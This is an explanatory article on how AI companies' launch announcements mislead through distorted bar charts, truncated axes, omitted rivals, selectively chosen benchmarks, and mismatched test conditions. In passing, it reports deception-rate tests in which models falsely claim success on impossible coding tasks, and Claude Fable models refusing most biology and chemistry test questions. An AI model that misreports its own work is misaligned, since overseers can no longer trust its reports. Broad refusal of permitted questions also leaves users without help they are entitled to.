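# Misleading charts and selective comparisons in AI model launch announcements

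## The GPT-5 livestream charts and how bar heights mislead

When an AI company releases a model, it also publishes the model's test scores. Most of these come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, so anyone can compare two models on the same tasks. The company puts its best results in a launch post, an announcement on its website written for customers and the press. Large companies often add a livestream, in which staff present the results on slides and demonstrate the product. The longest document is usually the system card, a technical report on the model's safety tests and often its abilities. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), for instance, has tables on how often the model invents facts, flatters its user or misreports its own work. Each table also includes an older OpenAI model as a baseline for comparison. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews AI releases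 at length, starts from the system card in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, but the livestream slides presumably reach many more people.

Companies compete on scores partly because outsiders can hardly judge a new model in its first hours, and a record on a well-known benchmark fits in a headline. The margins can be tiny. On August 5, 2025, Anthropic's launch post *Claude Opus 4.1* (2025) reported a score of 74.5% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. For each problem, the model gets a code repository and a description of a fault, and has to write a change that passes the tests. Two days later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) announced a new state of the art of 74.9%, measured on 477 of the 500 problems.

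### The coding chart

OpenAI presented GPT-5 in a livestream on August 7, 2025. About five minutes into the video, it showed a bar chart of SWE-bench Verified scores, which Kellogg (2025) described the same day in *Bluesky Thread*. GPT-5 had a stacked bar showing 52.8% without thinking (working through a problem before answering) and 74.9% with it. The bars next to it showed 69.1% for o3, OpenAI's earlier reasoning model, and 30.8% for GPT-4o, an older model for everyday chat.

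Those numbers were correct, but the bar heights did not match them. FlowingData, a data visualization site, pointed out that OpenAI had drawn the bar for 69.1 at the same height as the bar for 30.8, and the bar for 52.8 taller than both.

According to the chart's labels, GPT-5 scored 74.9 and o3 scored 69.1, a ratio of 1.08, so o3's bar should have been 92% as tall as GPT-5's. Instead, it was the same height as GPT-4o's bar, about 41% as tall as GPT-5's, which made GPT-5 seem 2.4 times (74.9/30.8) as good as its predecessor. The bars also reversed the ranking of o3 and GPT-5 without thinking. GPT-5 without thinking scored 16 points below o3, but its part of the GPT-5 bar stood well above the whole of o3's.

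| Bar | Score | Correct height (GPT-5 with thinking = 100) | Height if only o3's bar was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with thinking | 74.9% | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5 without thinking | 52.8% | 70 | 70 |
| o3 | 69.1% | 92 | 41 |
| GPT-4o | 30.8% | 41 | 41 |

Commenters on the forum Hacker News, in a thread that frontpage mirrors, suspected that somebody made the o3 bar by duplicating the GPT-4o bar and changing the label but forgetting the height. The reported proportions roughly fit. If only o3's bar was wrong, the 52.8 bar should be 1.7 times as tall as o3's, and Landymore, in *GPT-5 Launch Demo Plagued With Catastrophically Dumb Errors*, put it at nearly twice as tall. These are judgments by eye, not measurements of a video frame, so the copying slip is only a likely explanation.

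The presenter did not help viewers notice the misleading bar heights. In the transcript, *LIVE* (2025), a speaker introduced as Max remarked that "evals [evaluations] aren't everything", said that GPT-5 set a new high on SWE-bench, and moved on to the next benchmark without reading out a figure. About forty minutes later, a colleague, Michelle, correctly gave the comparison aloud as 74.9% against 69.1%.

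### The deception chart

At 30:30 in the video, OpenAI showed a chart of how often its models deceive. According to the system card, in the coding part of this test OpenAI gives the model a programming task it cannot complete, for example because it has no network access or the job is impossibly large. The deception rate is the share of responses in which the model misrepresents what it did, for instance by reporting success, so a lower rate is better.

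This time the error was in a label rather than in the height of the bars. OpenAI labeled GPT-5's bar 50.0 and o3's bar 47.4, but o3's bar was roughly three times as tall, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess*. OpenAI drew the slide's other two bars to scale. They showed how often each model still answered confidently after OpenAI removed the images from questions about images, which was 9% of the time for GPT-5 and 86.7% for o3. These bars rule out a charitable reading that the article considers, that OpenAI gave the better model the shorter bar because a low rate is good.

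PC Gamer reports that the chart OpenAI later put on its website shows 16.5% for GPT-5. The ratio of 47.4 to 16.5 is 2.9, which matches the bars in the video. The system card, released on the day of the launch, lists the same two figures, rounded to 0.17 and 0.47. It is unclear where the 50.0 came from. One Hacker News commenter judged by eye that the bar stood at about 15 and suspected a typo, another suggested that someone had misheard "fifteen" as "fifty", and a third guessed that the true value was 5.0.

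The two slides had opposite errors. The coding slide had correct labels but misleading bars, while on the deception slide the bars were more reliable than the false label. Only the coding error made GPT-5 look better than it was. The false label of 50.0 on the deception slide tripled GPT-5's deception rate and made a large improvement over o3 look like a slight decline, while the speaker was calling GPT-5 "significantly less deceptive". Many people who saw the short bar under that number thought this error flattered GPT-5 too.

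### Correction and explanation

The coding chart drew most of the ridicule. Landymore reports that the AI researcher Ege Erdil posted a screenshot of it and ranked it "among the worst chart crimes of the century". A chart crime is a chart that visually misrepresents its numbers, on purpose or by mistake. The technology site The Verge also covered the story. FlowingData found the episode awkward mainly because OpenAI was using a botched chart to advertise the accuracy of a product that depends on its users' trust.

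OpenAI had already corrected the coding chart by the time Kellogg posted it on launch day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote of "a mega chart screwup from us", and according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Apologizes for ‘Mega Chart Screwup’ from GPT-5 Launch*, he later explained that "people were working late and were very tired". OpenAI corrected the charts in the launch post but not in the video, and PC Gamer found the wrong charts still on OpenAI's YouTube channel at least four days later.

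Many viewers joked that GPT-5 must have made the slides. Altman blamed people rather than AI, but outsiders have only his word for that and don't know whether the model had any part in the charts.

There is some reason to suspect that the error was deliberate. Ordinary charting software sets a bar's height from its value, so a label of 69.1 on a bar drawn at the height for 30.8 suggests that someone set heights and labels separately, or changed one of them afterwards. The bar that was too short also belonged to the model that OpenAI most needed GPT-5 to beat. One Hacker News commenter imagined managers ordering a last-minute change to make the improvement look bigger.

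The case for an accident is much stronger, however. OpenAI published both coding scores in one sentence of *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* (2025) the same day, and a speaker read them out during the broadcast. The chart also printed o3's score above its bar, which a company trying to hide that score probably would not have done. Another error tripled GPT-5's deception rate, making the model look worse.

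An accident doesn't explain why nobody caught the mistakes. One plausible explanation is that people check a slide against what they expect to see. Staff who believed that GPT-5 was far better than o3 would find nothing odd in a chart where its bar towered over o3's, but they would probably have caught a mistake that shrank GPT-5's bar during rehearsal. They did miss the unflattering 50.0, but it appeared with a pair of bars that looked the way everyone expected. If this is right, honest mistakes in launch charts will still tend to favor the company presenting them, because people notice the unfavorable ones first.

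### Axes that start above zero

The o3 bar was an unusual mistake. Designers more often exaggerate a difference without making a mistake, by starting the vertical axis above zero. A bar represents its value by its length, so cutting the same amount off the bottom of every bar changes the proportions between them. This violates what the statistician Edward Tufte calls graphical integrity, the principle that proportions in a picture should match those in the data. *A Lie Reveals the Truth* (2019), a paper on chart design, uses the truncated bar chart as its example of a violation.

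Tufte also proposed a measure of the distortion, the lie factor:

lie factor = relative change in the graphic ÷ relative change in the data

A faithful chart has a lie factor of 1. In OpenAI's coding chart, GPT-5's bar was 143% taller than o3's, but its score was only 8.4% higher, a lie factor of about 17.

A launch chart can exaggerate a gain even when every label is correct and every bar ends at the right place on the axis. In an invented example, the old model scores 72, the new one scores 75, and the axis starts at 70. The visible bars are 2 and 5 units tall, so the second is 150% taller than the first, but the score has risen by only 3/72, or about 4.2%. The lie factor is the ratio of these two increases, 1.5 ÷ (3/72) = 36, which is about twice that of the chart Erdil put among the worst of the century.

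The lie factor does not depend on the size of the improvement. If the old score is *a*, the new score is *b* and the axis starts at *t*, the relative difference is (*b* − *a*)/(*a* − *t*) between the bars and (*b* − *a*)/*a* in the data. Dividing the first by the second gives a lie factor of *a*/(*a* − *t*), which grows as the start of the axis approaches the old score. With an old score of 72, an axis starting at 50 gives a lie factor of 3.3, and one starting at 70 gives 36.

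Anthropic published a chart with a truncated axis in the same week as the GPT-5 launch. *Opus 4.1 Released* (Kellogg, 2025) describes the lead chart for Claude Opus 4.1, which had two bars, 72.5% for the previous version and 74.5% for the new one, on an axis that ran from 50 to 80. The new bar was 8.9% taller for a score 2.8% higher, a lie factor of 3.2. People mocked the chart for making the improvement look unimpressive. Zvi Mowshowitz made this criticism in *Opus 4.1 Is An Incremental Improvement* and quoted the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who called it "the worst graph you could have led with". Mowshowitz would have led with reports from business customers, who described larger gains in practice. Nobody he quoted complained that the axis had already tripled the apparent gain.

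Experiments suggest that numbers on the axis don't keep even careful readers from being misled. *Truncating Bar Graphs Persistently Misleads Viewers* (Yang, Restrepo and colleagues, 2021) reports five studies in which people perceived the differences in a bar chart as larger when the vertical axis did not start at zero. A 2019 preprint by Yang, Restrepo and Stanley found that expertise gave little protection. PhD students in both quantitative fields and the humanities were susceptible, and the quantitative students did slightly better only when the researchers had given no warning about truncated axes. In Leiden University's *Misleading bar and pie charts* (2022), the science communication researcher Winnifred Wijnker says that people can take in a graph at a glance and often don't take the time to look properly. Her own research found, though, that people misled by a graph do not necessarily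 stay misled.

Some research has found less harm from truncated axes. In *To Cut or Not To Cut*, Long and Kay (2024) asked participants for quantities rather than impressions. Participants saw paired bars showing a firm's profits in 2020 and 2021 for each of six months, with either a full or a truncated axis. Some had to decide which of two months had the larger gap between the years, or the larger percentage change; others had to estimate one gap or one ratio. Truncation made no difference to performance on gaps. It worsened performance on percentage changes, but mainly where it reversed the apparent order of the changes being compared.

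Such a reversal can easily happen on a launch slide that shows several benchmarks on one axis. Suppose a new model goes from 60 to 72 on one test, a 20% gain, and from 50 to 58 on another, a 16% gain. If the axis starts at 40, the first visible bar grows from 20 to 32 units, or 60%, and the second from 10 to 18, or 80%. The smaller gain now looks larger. By the inequality that Long and Kay derive, any axis starting above 30 would reverse the order of these two gains.

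The experiments conflict less than they seem to. A person who subtracts 72.5 from 74.5 will get 2 on almost any axis. Yang and colleagues measured how big the difference feels, and viewers who see a slide for ten seconds probably take away little more than that impression.

There are also good reasons to cut an axis. Long and Kay give the example of a *National Review* chart of global average temperature whose axis extended down to zero, which flattened the warming trend until it almost disappeared. Benchmarks have a similar problem near the top of the scale. During the GPT-5 livestream, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that models were starting to saturate the tests, and spoke of moving between 98 and 99%. On an axis from zero those two bars look the same, although the number of failures has halved. A company that wants to show the improvement can plot the failure rates instead, as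 bars of 2% and 1% on an axis that starts at zero. It can also use dots, which show values by position rather than length.

This defense of truncation only works if the small difference is real. The two points between the Claude versions amount to ten problems out of 500. If the 500 are treated as a sample of software problems in general, a score near 73% has a standard error of about two points, as large as the gain. Without error bars to show this uncertainty, a truncated axis can make noise look like progress. EvalEval Coalition's *The AI Evaluation Chart Crisis* (2025), which discussed the week's launches together, noted a complaint that error bars were missing.

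Disputes over scale have continued, and not only about bar charts. In 2026 Anthropic replaced a chart in its launch post for Claude Sonnet 5 that plotted scores on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, against cost. In the original, Sonnet 5 lagged behind the company's Opus 4.8. Schmalbach writes in *Anthropic Changed the Sonnet 5 Chart After It Made Sonnet Look Bad* that the replacement has a wider curve and more room on the cost axis, and that Sonnet now looks as if it could reach Opus's level for enough money. According to Anthropic's changelog, the first chart used a simpler method than the company's standard one and so underestimated the model. That may well be true, and Anthropic did record the change. But it changed the test method and the axis range together, so readers comparing the two charts cannot tell by eye how much of Sonnet's better showing comes from each.

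## Which rival models and which tests are shown

OpenAI's corrected coding chart had every bar at the right height but still compared GPT-5 only with OpenAI's own older models. Including Claude Opus 4.1 would have reduced GPT-5's lead from almost six points to a near tie. OpenAI may not have had time to add that model, which had come out two days earlier, but the previous version, Claude Opus 4, had been available since May and would have cut the lead to 2.4 points.

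### Missing rivals

In his review of the launch, Mowshowitz complained that OpenAI's announcements "act like other AI companies don't exist". He attributed this to incentives. OpenAI has a very large share of the consumer market, so it presumably gains little by telling its users about alternatives.

Readers who want a comparison then have to find the scores themselves, as Mowshowitz did for several tests. He noted that xAI's Grok 4 Heavy had already scored 44.4% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, so GPT-5 had not set a record. OpenAI also reported a big improvement on its own long-document benchmark, but he could not easily find figures for Claude Opus.

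He also noticed that one chart included GPT-5 Pro, a version that spends extra computing power on each question, but not o3-pro, which OpenAI lists in the system card as its predecessor. The gap between o3 and GPT-5 Pro on such a chart comes from both a better model and more computing power per question, and without o3-pro nobody can tell how much each contributed.

Another chart showed how well models resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model will read. It included Claude Sonnet 3.7 but not Opus 4 or Opus 4.1. OpenAI may not have chosen which models to include, because an outside security company, Gray Swan, ran the test.

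OpenAI does give a reason for leaving other companies out of its safety results. It says in the system card that comparing GPT-5 with its predecessor helps "to understand the progression of safety". That is reasonable, since people who are about to be moved from o3 to GPT-5 will want to know what has changed. But it doesn't explain why the capability charts in the launch post leave out other companies, and a table can show both a predecessor and a rival. OpenAI did this in a later launch post, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), for an internal safety test of models operating a computer. Astra scored 2.4%, OpenAI's previous model 22.0% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 9.5%, where lower is better.

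### Outdated baselines

A company can also choose the right rival but compare its model with an old version of that rival. *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024), by model evaluation researcher Lawrence Chan, describes one such case. When Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus, it reported higher scores than an older version of GPT-4 on several well-known benchmarks. Opus led 86.8% to 86.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects; 84.9% to 67% on HumanEval, a coding test; and 50.45% to 35.7% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

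Anthropic had taken the GPT-4 scores from OpenAI's original announcement of March 2023. By the time Claude 3 came out, OpenAI was offering a newer version, GPT-4 Turbo. Anthropic did mention in a footnote that researchers at Microsoft had reported higher scores for GPT-4, perhaps because they had written better prompts. Chan read the Microsoft team's code and found no special prompting. The team had tested GPT-4 Turbo, which scored higher than Opus on more than half of the benchmarks on which both models had been tested.

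Chan says it "wasn't unreasonable" for Anthropic to use the scores OpenAI had published, and he does not accuse Anthropic of cheating. OpenAI often updated its models without much notice or new benchmark results, so even researchers at other companies struggled to pick the right version to compare against, and sometimes they could no longer access the one they wanted. Chan had used all of these models and thought that Claude 3, at its release, was slightly better than any available GPT-4 model. So readers of Anthropic's post probably reached roughly the right conclusion, but the scores were weak evidence for it.

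The defense is fair to Anthropic, but outdated baselines still tend to favor the company that uses them. Companies usually improve a model after its release, although Chan notes that they sometimes replace it with a cheaper and weaker one. A rival's published score will therefore usually be too low, even if a company copies it in good faith. The remedy is to test the current version. OpenAI retested its own older models for the GPT-5 system card, and warned that the results might differ slightly from those it had published when the models launched.

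### Selected tests

Companies can choose from dozens of benchmarks, and Chan says the easiest way to make a model look good is to show only the ones on which it beats its rivals. His example is OpenAI's 2024 launch post for GPT-4o, which reported six of the ten standard benchmarks that Anthropic had used for Claude 3. The selection also differed from the one in OpenAI's GPT-4 post. Chan wondered whether GPT-4o had done worse than Claude 3 Opus on the other four, but he gave no scores that would answer the question.

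An invented example shows how much a selection can do. Two models take the same six tests:

| Test | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Math | **88** | 82 |
| Science questions | **84** | 81 |
| Long documents | **79** | 74 |
| Coding | 71 | **76** |
| Web search | 60 | **66** |
| Spreadsheets | 55 | **58** |
| Average of all six | 72.8 | 72.8 |

The two models have the same average score across all six tests, but each maker could use correct scores to show its own model ahead. If the maker of A publishes only the first three tests, A leads on each one and averages 83.7 to B's 79.0. If the maker of B publishes only the other three, B leads on each one and averages 66.7 to A's 62.0.

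A company that runs enough tests can nearly always find several that its model wins. Suppose two equally good models each have an even chance of winning any test, and the results are independent. If five tests are chosen in advance, the chance that a given model wins all five is 1/2⁵, or about 3%. If its maker instead runs twenty tests and publishes the five best results, the model needs to win only five of the twenty, which has a 99.4% chance of happening. Real benchmarks overlap in what they measure, which narrows the gap between these figures, but choosing tests after seeing the results is still a large advantage.

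The same thing can happen inside a single benchmark, because an overall score hides how a model did on each part. Google's PaLM scored 69.6% on MMLU against 65% for code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from the GPT-3.5 family. But code-davinci-002 was substantially better on the coding and math questions, and Chan says people now generally consider it the better model for most uses.

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) examines how often companies choose different tests. It covers the announcements of 139 models released in 2025 by 11 large developers, including American, European and Chinese companies and the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. The researchers read the press releases and blog posts and recorded by hand every benchmark mentioned, 231 in all. They left out system cards and similar technical documents because they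 wanted to know what developers advertise to the public.

Of the 231 benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) appeared for only one model. The most popular benchmark, a set of problems from the 2025 round of a US high school math competition, appeared in only 46.8% of the announcements, and the fifteenth most popular appeared in 16%. For most pairs of models, the two announcements therefore have few scores that readers can compare.

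Developers also disagreed about what the tests measure. LiveCodeBench was designed to test coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it that way. Others filed it under reasoning or agents, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Developers also tested their own models on 36 benchmarks that they had wholly or partly made themselves. OpenAI alone used ten that it had made.

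Baack and colleagues conclude that benchmarks in announcements now work more as "flexible narrative devices" than as standard measurements. Their counts are good evidence that announcements are hard to compare, but weaker evidence about motives. The sample includes models that generate images, audio and video, which need different tests from chatbots. Developers also have honest reasons to drop a test that every good model now passes, and 28.1% of the benchmarks were less than a year old. Above all, the researchers could count only published scores, and nobody can show that a company hid bad results without the results it left out.

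*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) uses a simple method to reduce the selective choice of tests. It takes the main results tables from five companies' release reports and keeps only the benchmarks that at least two of the companies used, which excludes tests that suit only one company's model.

### Comparison tables in autumn 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and said that the model outperformed every rival, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* (2026). Mowshowitz's complaint about missing competitors does not apply to this launch, because OpenAI's table includes three Anthropic models (Claude Fable 5.1, Fable 5 and Opus 5) and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The change from earlier launches fits his explanation, since a company that wants to be seen overtaking a rival has to name that rival.

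Flash was probably the right Google model to compare against, though it may look like an easy rival to beat because it is not Google's top class of model. Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of AI models, reports in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) that Google had gone more than seven months without releasing a larger proprietary model. The last one, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 11 points lower than 3.8 Flash on Artificial Analysis' index.

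OpenAI's table has 40 rows, but 13 of them have no score for any other company's model. Fable 5.1, the strongest model in the table by Artificial Analysis' index, has a score in only 17 rows. Eight rows are tests that OpenAI labels as internal, which outsiders generally cannot repeat.

OpenAI explains some of the gaps in a footnote. It left both Fable models out of three biology and chemistry tests because they refused most of the questions. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that independent testers had already run into the same problem. Vals AI, a testing company, recorded a score of 93.18% on the hardest part of GPQA when an older Claude model answered the questions Fable 5 refused, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. So OpenAI had a good reason to leave the Fable models out, but the footnote doesn't mention Opus 5 or Gemini, whose scores are missing from the same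 three rows.

OpenAI's table includes five rows in which a Claude model scores higher than Astra. One is Humanity's Last Exam, where Fable 5.1 leads by 65.0% to 57.2%. Three of the five are among the six coding rows, with margins of about a point or less, but in the text of the same post OpenAI calls Astra "the best model for software engineering to date".

Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), compares the model with GPT-6 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and two older Claude models on 14 tests. Seven of the tests have no score for Carbon, and three of those have no score for any other company's model. On two cybersecurity tests and one protein design test, the Fable 5.2 column contains the score of Mythos 5.2. OpenAI describes the Mythos models as Fable with fewer safeguards. Anthropic labels these scores correctly, but most customers can't get that performance, because Fable's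 safeguards pass many questions in these fields to weaker models.

The table was also soon out of date. Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 in early November. By November 18, both competitors had newer models out, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, whose release Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that day. Anthropic could not have tested them for the launch, but a customer who visits the product page later may think the models in the table are still the competitors' latest.

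Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30 and published another launch post on October 13. The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run site, searched the text of the October post for the names of rivals and found none (*Argon's Post Never Says Astra, Opus or Fable in Text*, 2026). Google wrote only that Argon outperforms "other frontier models". The names were in an image of a table comparing Argon with three rivals on 19 tests. Argon led on 13, tied on one and trailed on five. The French site Actu Alt Plus, in *Gemini 4 Argon benchmark* (2026), credits Argon with 14 wins, presumably counting the tie, and adds that Claude Opus 5.5 had the best average in coding.

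Google also left a strong competitor off its chart of the Vals Index, a combined test of office and programming work. Argon still scored 1.9 points higher than that model, according to The Stochastic Parrot, so the chart showed the right winner but hid how close the result was.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rivals shown | Claude Fable 5.1, Fable 5 and Opus 5; Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-6 Astra; Gemini 4 Carbon | GPT-6 Astra; Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 |
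| Rows or tests | 40 | 14 | 19 |
| Tests where another company's model leads | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Some of the tests | Terminal-Bench 4.0, DeepSWE, AutomationBench, FrontierMath, ExploitBench | FrontierCode 2.0, AutomationBench, OSWorld 2.1, Remote Labor Index | DeepSWE, AutomationBench, Vals Index, LVBench, CWE-bench |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's tables are long, but they have only three tests in common in the same version: AutomationBench, Terminal-Bench Science and Humanity's Last Exam. Both companies also used FrontierCode and OSWorld, but in different editions, so readers cannot compare those scores between the tables.

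AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can carry out business tasks from start to finish, appears in all three announcements. In September, Astra led OpenAI's table on it with 41.4%. Four weeks later, Google reported a higher score for Argon, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng in *谷歌反击！Gemini 4 Argon性能比肩Astra，成本仅60%* (2026). In Anthropic's November table, Astra ranks fourth of five with the same 41.4%, and Google's Carbon leads with 53.9%.

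## Test conditions behind the numbers

Comparing Astra's 41.4% on AutomationBench with Carbon's 53.9% only makes sense if both models were tested under similar conditions. The companies choose many of those conditions themselves, including which tasks to count, what extra instructions to give, how many attempts to allow, and how much the model works through a problem before answering (its reasoning effort). They also choose the harness, the software and tools the model runs with during a test. Sometimes they test a version of the model that customers never get. Any of these choices can move a score by more than the gap between two leading models.

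### GPT-5 against Claude Opus 4.1

GPT-5's 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.1's 74.5%, was based on 477 of the 500 tasks, while Anthropic counted all 500. GPT-5 solved about 357.3 tasks (0.749 × 477). With the 23 omitted tasks included, its score would be between about 71.5% (357.3/500) if it had failed them all and 76.1% (380.3/500) if it had passed them all. Opus 4.1's score falls within that range, so the published figures don't show which model did better. GPT-5 would have needed to solve at least 16 of the 23 to stay ahead, and at its 74.9% success rate it would have solved about 17.

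OpenAI says it left these tasks out because their solutions did not reliably pass on its systems. This apparently refers to the benchmark's own reference solutions, in which case OpenAI's systems might have marked even a perfect answer wrong. OpenAI published the names of all 23 tasks, and the same 23 are listed in its April 2025 post *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, so it did not pick out tasks that GPT-5 had failed. That post gave two scores for GPT‑4.1, 54.6% on 477 tasks and 52.1% with the other 23 counted as failures. OpenAI did not give the lower figure for GPT-5, and that figure would have been below Opus 4.1's score.

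At least one commentator calculated a score anyway by marking all 23 tasks as failures, which gave 71.5%. Mowshowitz objected that this was so uncharitable that the result was invalid. He is right that 71.5% is a poor estimate of GPT-5's score, but it is still useful as a lower limit.

OpenAI's omission of 23 tasks probably made little difference. According to *SWE-bench Verified* by Epoch AI, a research institute that runs its own tests of AI models, leaving out tasks that would not run was fairly common. Anthropic used 489 tasks for Claude Sonnet 3.7, before it got all 500 working. Epoch leaves out 16, and found that doing so would change another tester's score for GPT-5 mini, a smaller model, from 59.9% to 59.8%. At least one run had solved 11 of the 16, so most were not impossible. Epoch's 16 tasks are not the same set as OpenAI's 23, but the reasons for leaving them out are similar.

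Running all 500 tasks would not have shown whether the 0.4-point gap reflected a real difference either. Like the scores of the two Claude versions, each score has a standard error of about two points, by the formula √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) for a score *p* on *n* tasks. If the samples were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.8 points, seven times the gap. The real figure is smaller because the models took mostly the same tasks. If, for example, there were 50 tasks out of 500 that only one of the two models solved, it would be √50/500, or 1.4 points, which is still more than three times the gap. GPT-5's lead of 5.8 points over o3 is much better evidence of a real difference, since it is twice the standard error even if we treat the samples as independent.

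The companies also ran the test differently. OpenAI gave GPT-5 a short extra prompt telling it to verify its solutions thoroughly, and says the same prompt did not help o3. That reasonably addresses the suspicion that the prompt produced GPT-5's lead over o3. But OpenAI doesn't say how much the prompt helped GPT-5, and the o3 result doesn't show whether it would have helped Claude. OpenAI also ran GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, while Anthropic ran Opus 4.1 without extended thinking, in a simple harness with one tool for running commands and another for editing files.

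Anthropic also adjusted the conditions of other tests. For TAU-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop, the company told Claude to write down its thoughts as it worked and raised the step limit from 30 to 100. The higher limit can't have mattered much, since most attempts took fewer than 30 steps and only one took more than 50.

Outside testers got different rankings when they used their own setups. The benchmark's own team, SWE-bench (2025), ran GPT-5 in a minimal harness where the model issues one command at a time, and left reasoning effort at its default of medium. GPT-5 scored level with Claude Sonnet 4, and Claude Opus 4 stayed first. Vals AI ranked GPT-5 first, 3.8% ahead of Sonnet 4. Epoch AI changed its harness, test environments and token limits in February 2026, and scores rose so much that its main graph now leaves out the older results.

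The benchmark has since lost much of its value. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published that same month, explains that the company stopped reporting scores on it because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests rejected correct solutions.

### Prompts, graders and repeated attempts

When OpenAI launched GPT-4o in 2024, it compared MMLU scores obtained by different methods. It reported 88.7% for GPT-4o, using a prompt that made the model reason step by step, while the other models' scores came from tests without such a prompt. Chan found that GPT-4o scored 87.2% under the same method as the other models, which cut its lead over Claude 3 Opus from 1.9 points to 0.4. OpenAI's caption mentioned the step-by-step prompt but did not make clear that the other models were tested without it.

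Giving every model the same prompt is not always fair either. Chan notes that step-by-step prompting usually helps, but that Google's PaLM often did worse with it. A company could therefore reasonably test each model with the prompt that suits it best. But a company knows its own model far better than its rivals' models, and has more reason to look for the best prompt for its own.

Scores also depend on how the answers are graded. MultiChallenge tests whether a model follows instructions over a long conversation, and another AI model grades the answers. GPT-4.1 scored 38.3% with the default grader, GPT-4o, and 46.2% when OpenAI used o3-mini instead. OpenAI says the default grader often made mistakes, so the o3-mini scores are probably more accurate. But GPT-5's 69.6% came from the o3-mini grader, and a reader who compares it with a rival's score from the default grader will overestimate the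 gap. Grading also affected GPQA, where GPT-4o's score rose from about 46% to 54% when a model, instead of a fixed text pattern, was used to find the final answer in its response.

The number of attempts per question caused a public dispute in February 2025. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had published a chart in which two versions of its Grok 3 beat OpenAI's o3-mini-high on AIME 2025, a math competition for US high school students. ChainCatcher's *OpenAI employees publicly accused xAI's latest AI model Grok3* (2025) reports the objection that xAI had left out o3-mini-high's score under "cons@64", a method in which the model answers each question 64 times and its most common answer counts.

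Taking a model's most common answer over many attempts can raise its score a great deal. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and gives each of six wrong answers 10% of the time. A single attempt will probably fail, but after 64 attempts the right answer will have the most votes more than 99% of the time. Voting doesn't help if the model keeps making the same mistake.

Single-attempt scores reverse the order of the models on xAI's chart. According to Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy*, Grok 3 scored 77.3 and Grok 3 mini 82, against 86.6 for o3-mini-high. xAI had published its own two single-attempt scores. Igor Babuschkin, one of its co-founders, replied that xAI was only copying what OpenAI did. His complaint about OpenAI may be fair, but a score based on a vote over 64 answers still isn't comparable with one based on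 a single answer.

A company can avoid the problem by reporting both single-attempt and multiple-attempt scores for every model. OpenAI did this in the launch post for GPT-6 Astra with SRE-Bench, a software reverse-engineering test. Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks on a single attempt and 99.2% within four attempts, while the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 55.9% and 68.7%.

### Models that customers can't use

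A company may also publish scores for a model that it hasn't released. In 2025, Meta faced reports that it had inflated the results for its Llama 4 model by testing an internal version instead of the public one. Meta denied this, but *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) recalls that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results. LeCun's seniority makes his admission strong evidence against the denial.

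Small differences in test conditions are routine, and companies often disclose them. OpenAI says it tests its models in a research environment or through its developer interface, so the results may differ slightly from those in ChatGPT. OpenAI also put Mythos scores in the Fable columns for two tests in the Astra table, as Anthropic later did on its own product page. If this made any difference, it probably helped Anthropic.

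### The harness on ARC-AGI-3

The harness made a much bigger difference at the Astra launch. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple games without instructions, so the player has to explore to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, the foundation that created the test, ran Astra in two harnesses and published the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the standard harness, which is the same for all models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The other harness, called the provider adapter, used features OpenAI had designed for its models. It preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and compressed long conversations, so Astra could build on its earlier work.

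| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort mattered a lot in the standard harness and hardly at all in the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra with no reasoning effort in the adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the standard harness by 34 points. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000, while the one that scored 62.7% cost about $26,000.

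In its launch table, OpenAI put Astra's 99.9% next to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI says in a footnote that it ran Astra in its own harness, which changes two settings "to better match real-world performance" and does not specifically target this test. But Sol's 7.8% came from the standard harness, so the row combines the effects of a better model and a better harness. TNW, which had repeated the comparison without this caveat, says the fair comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%.

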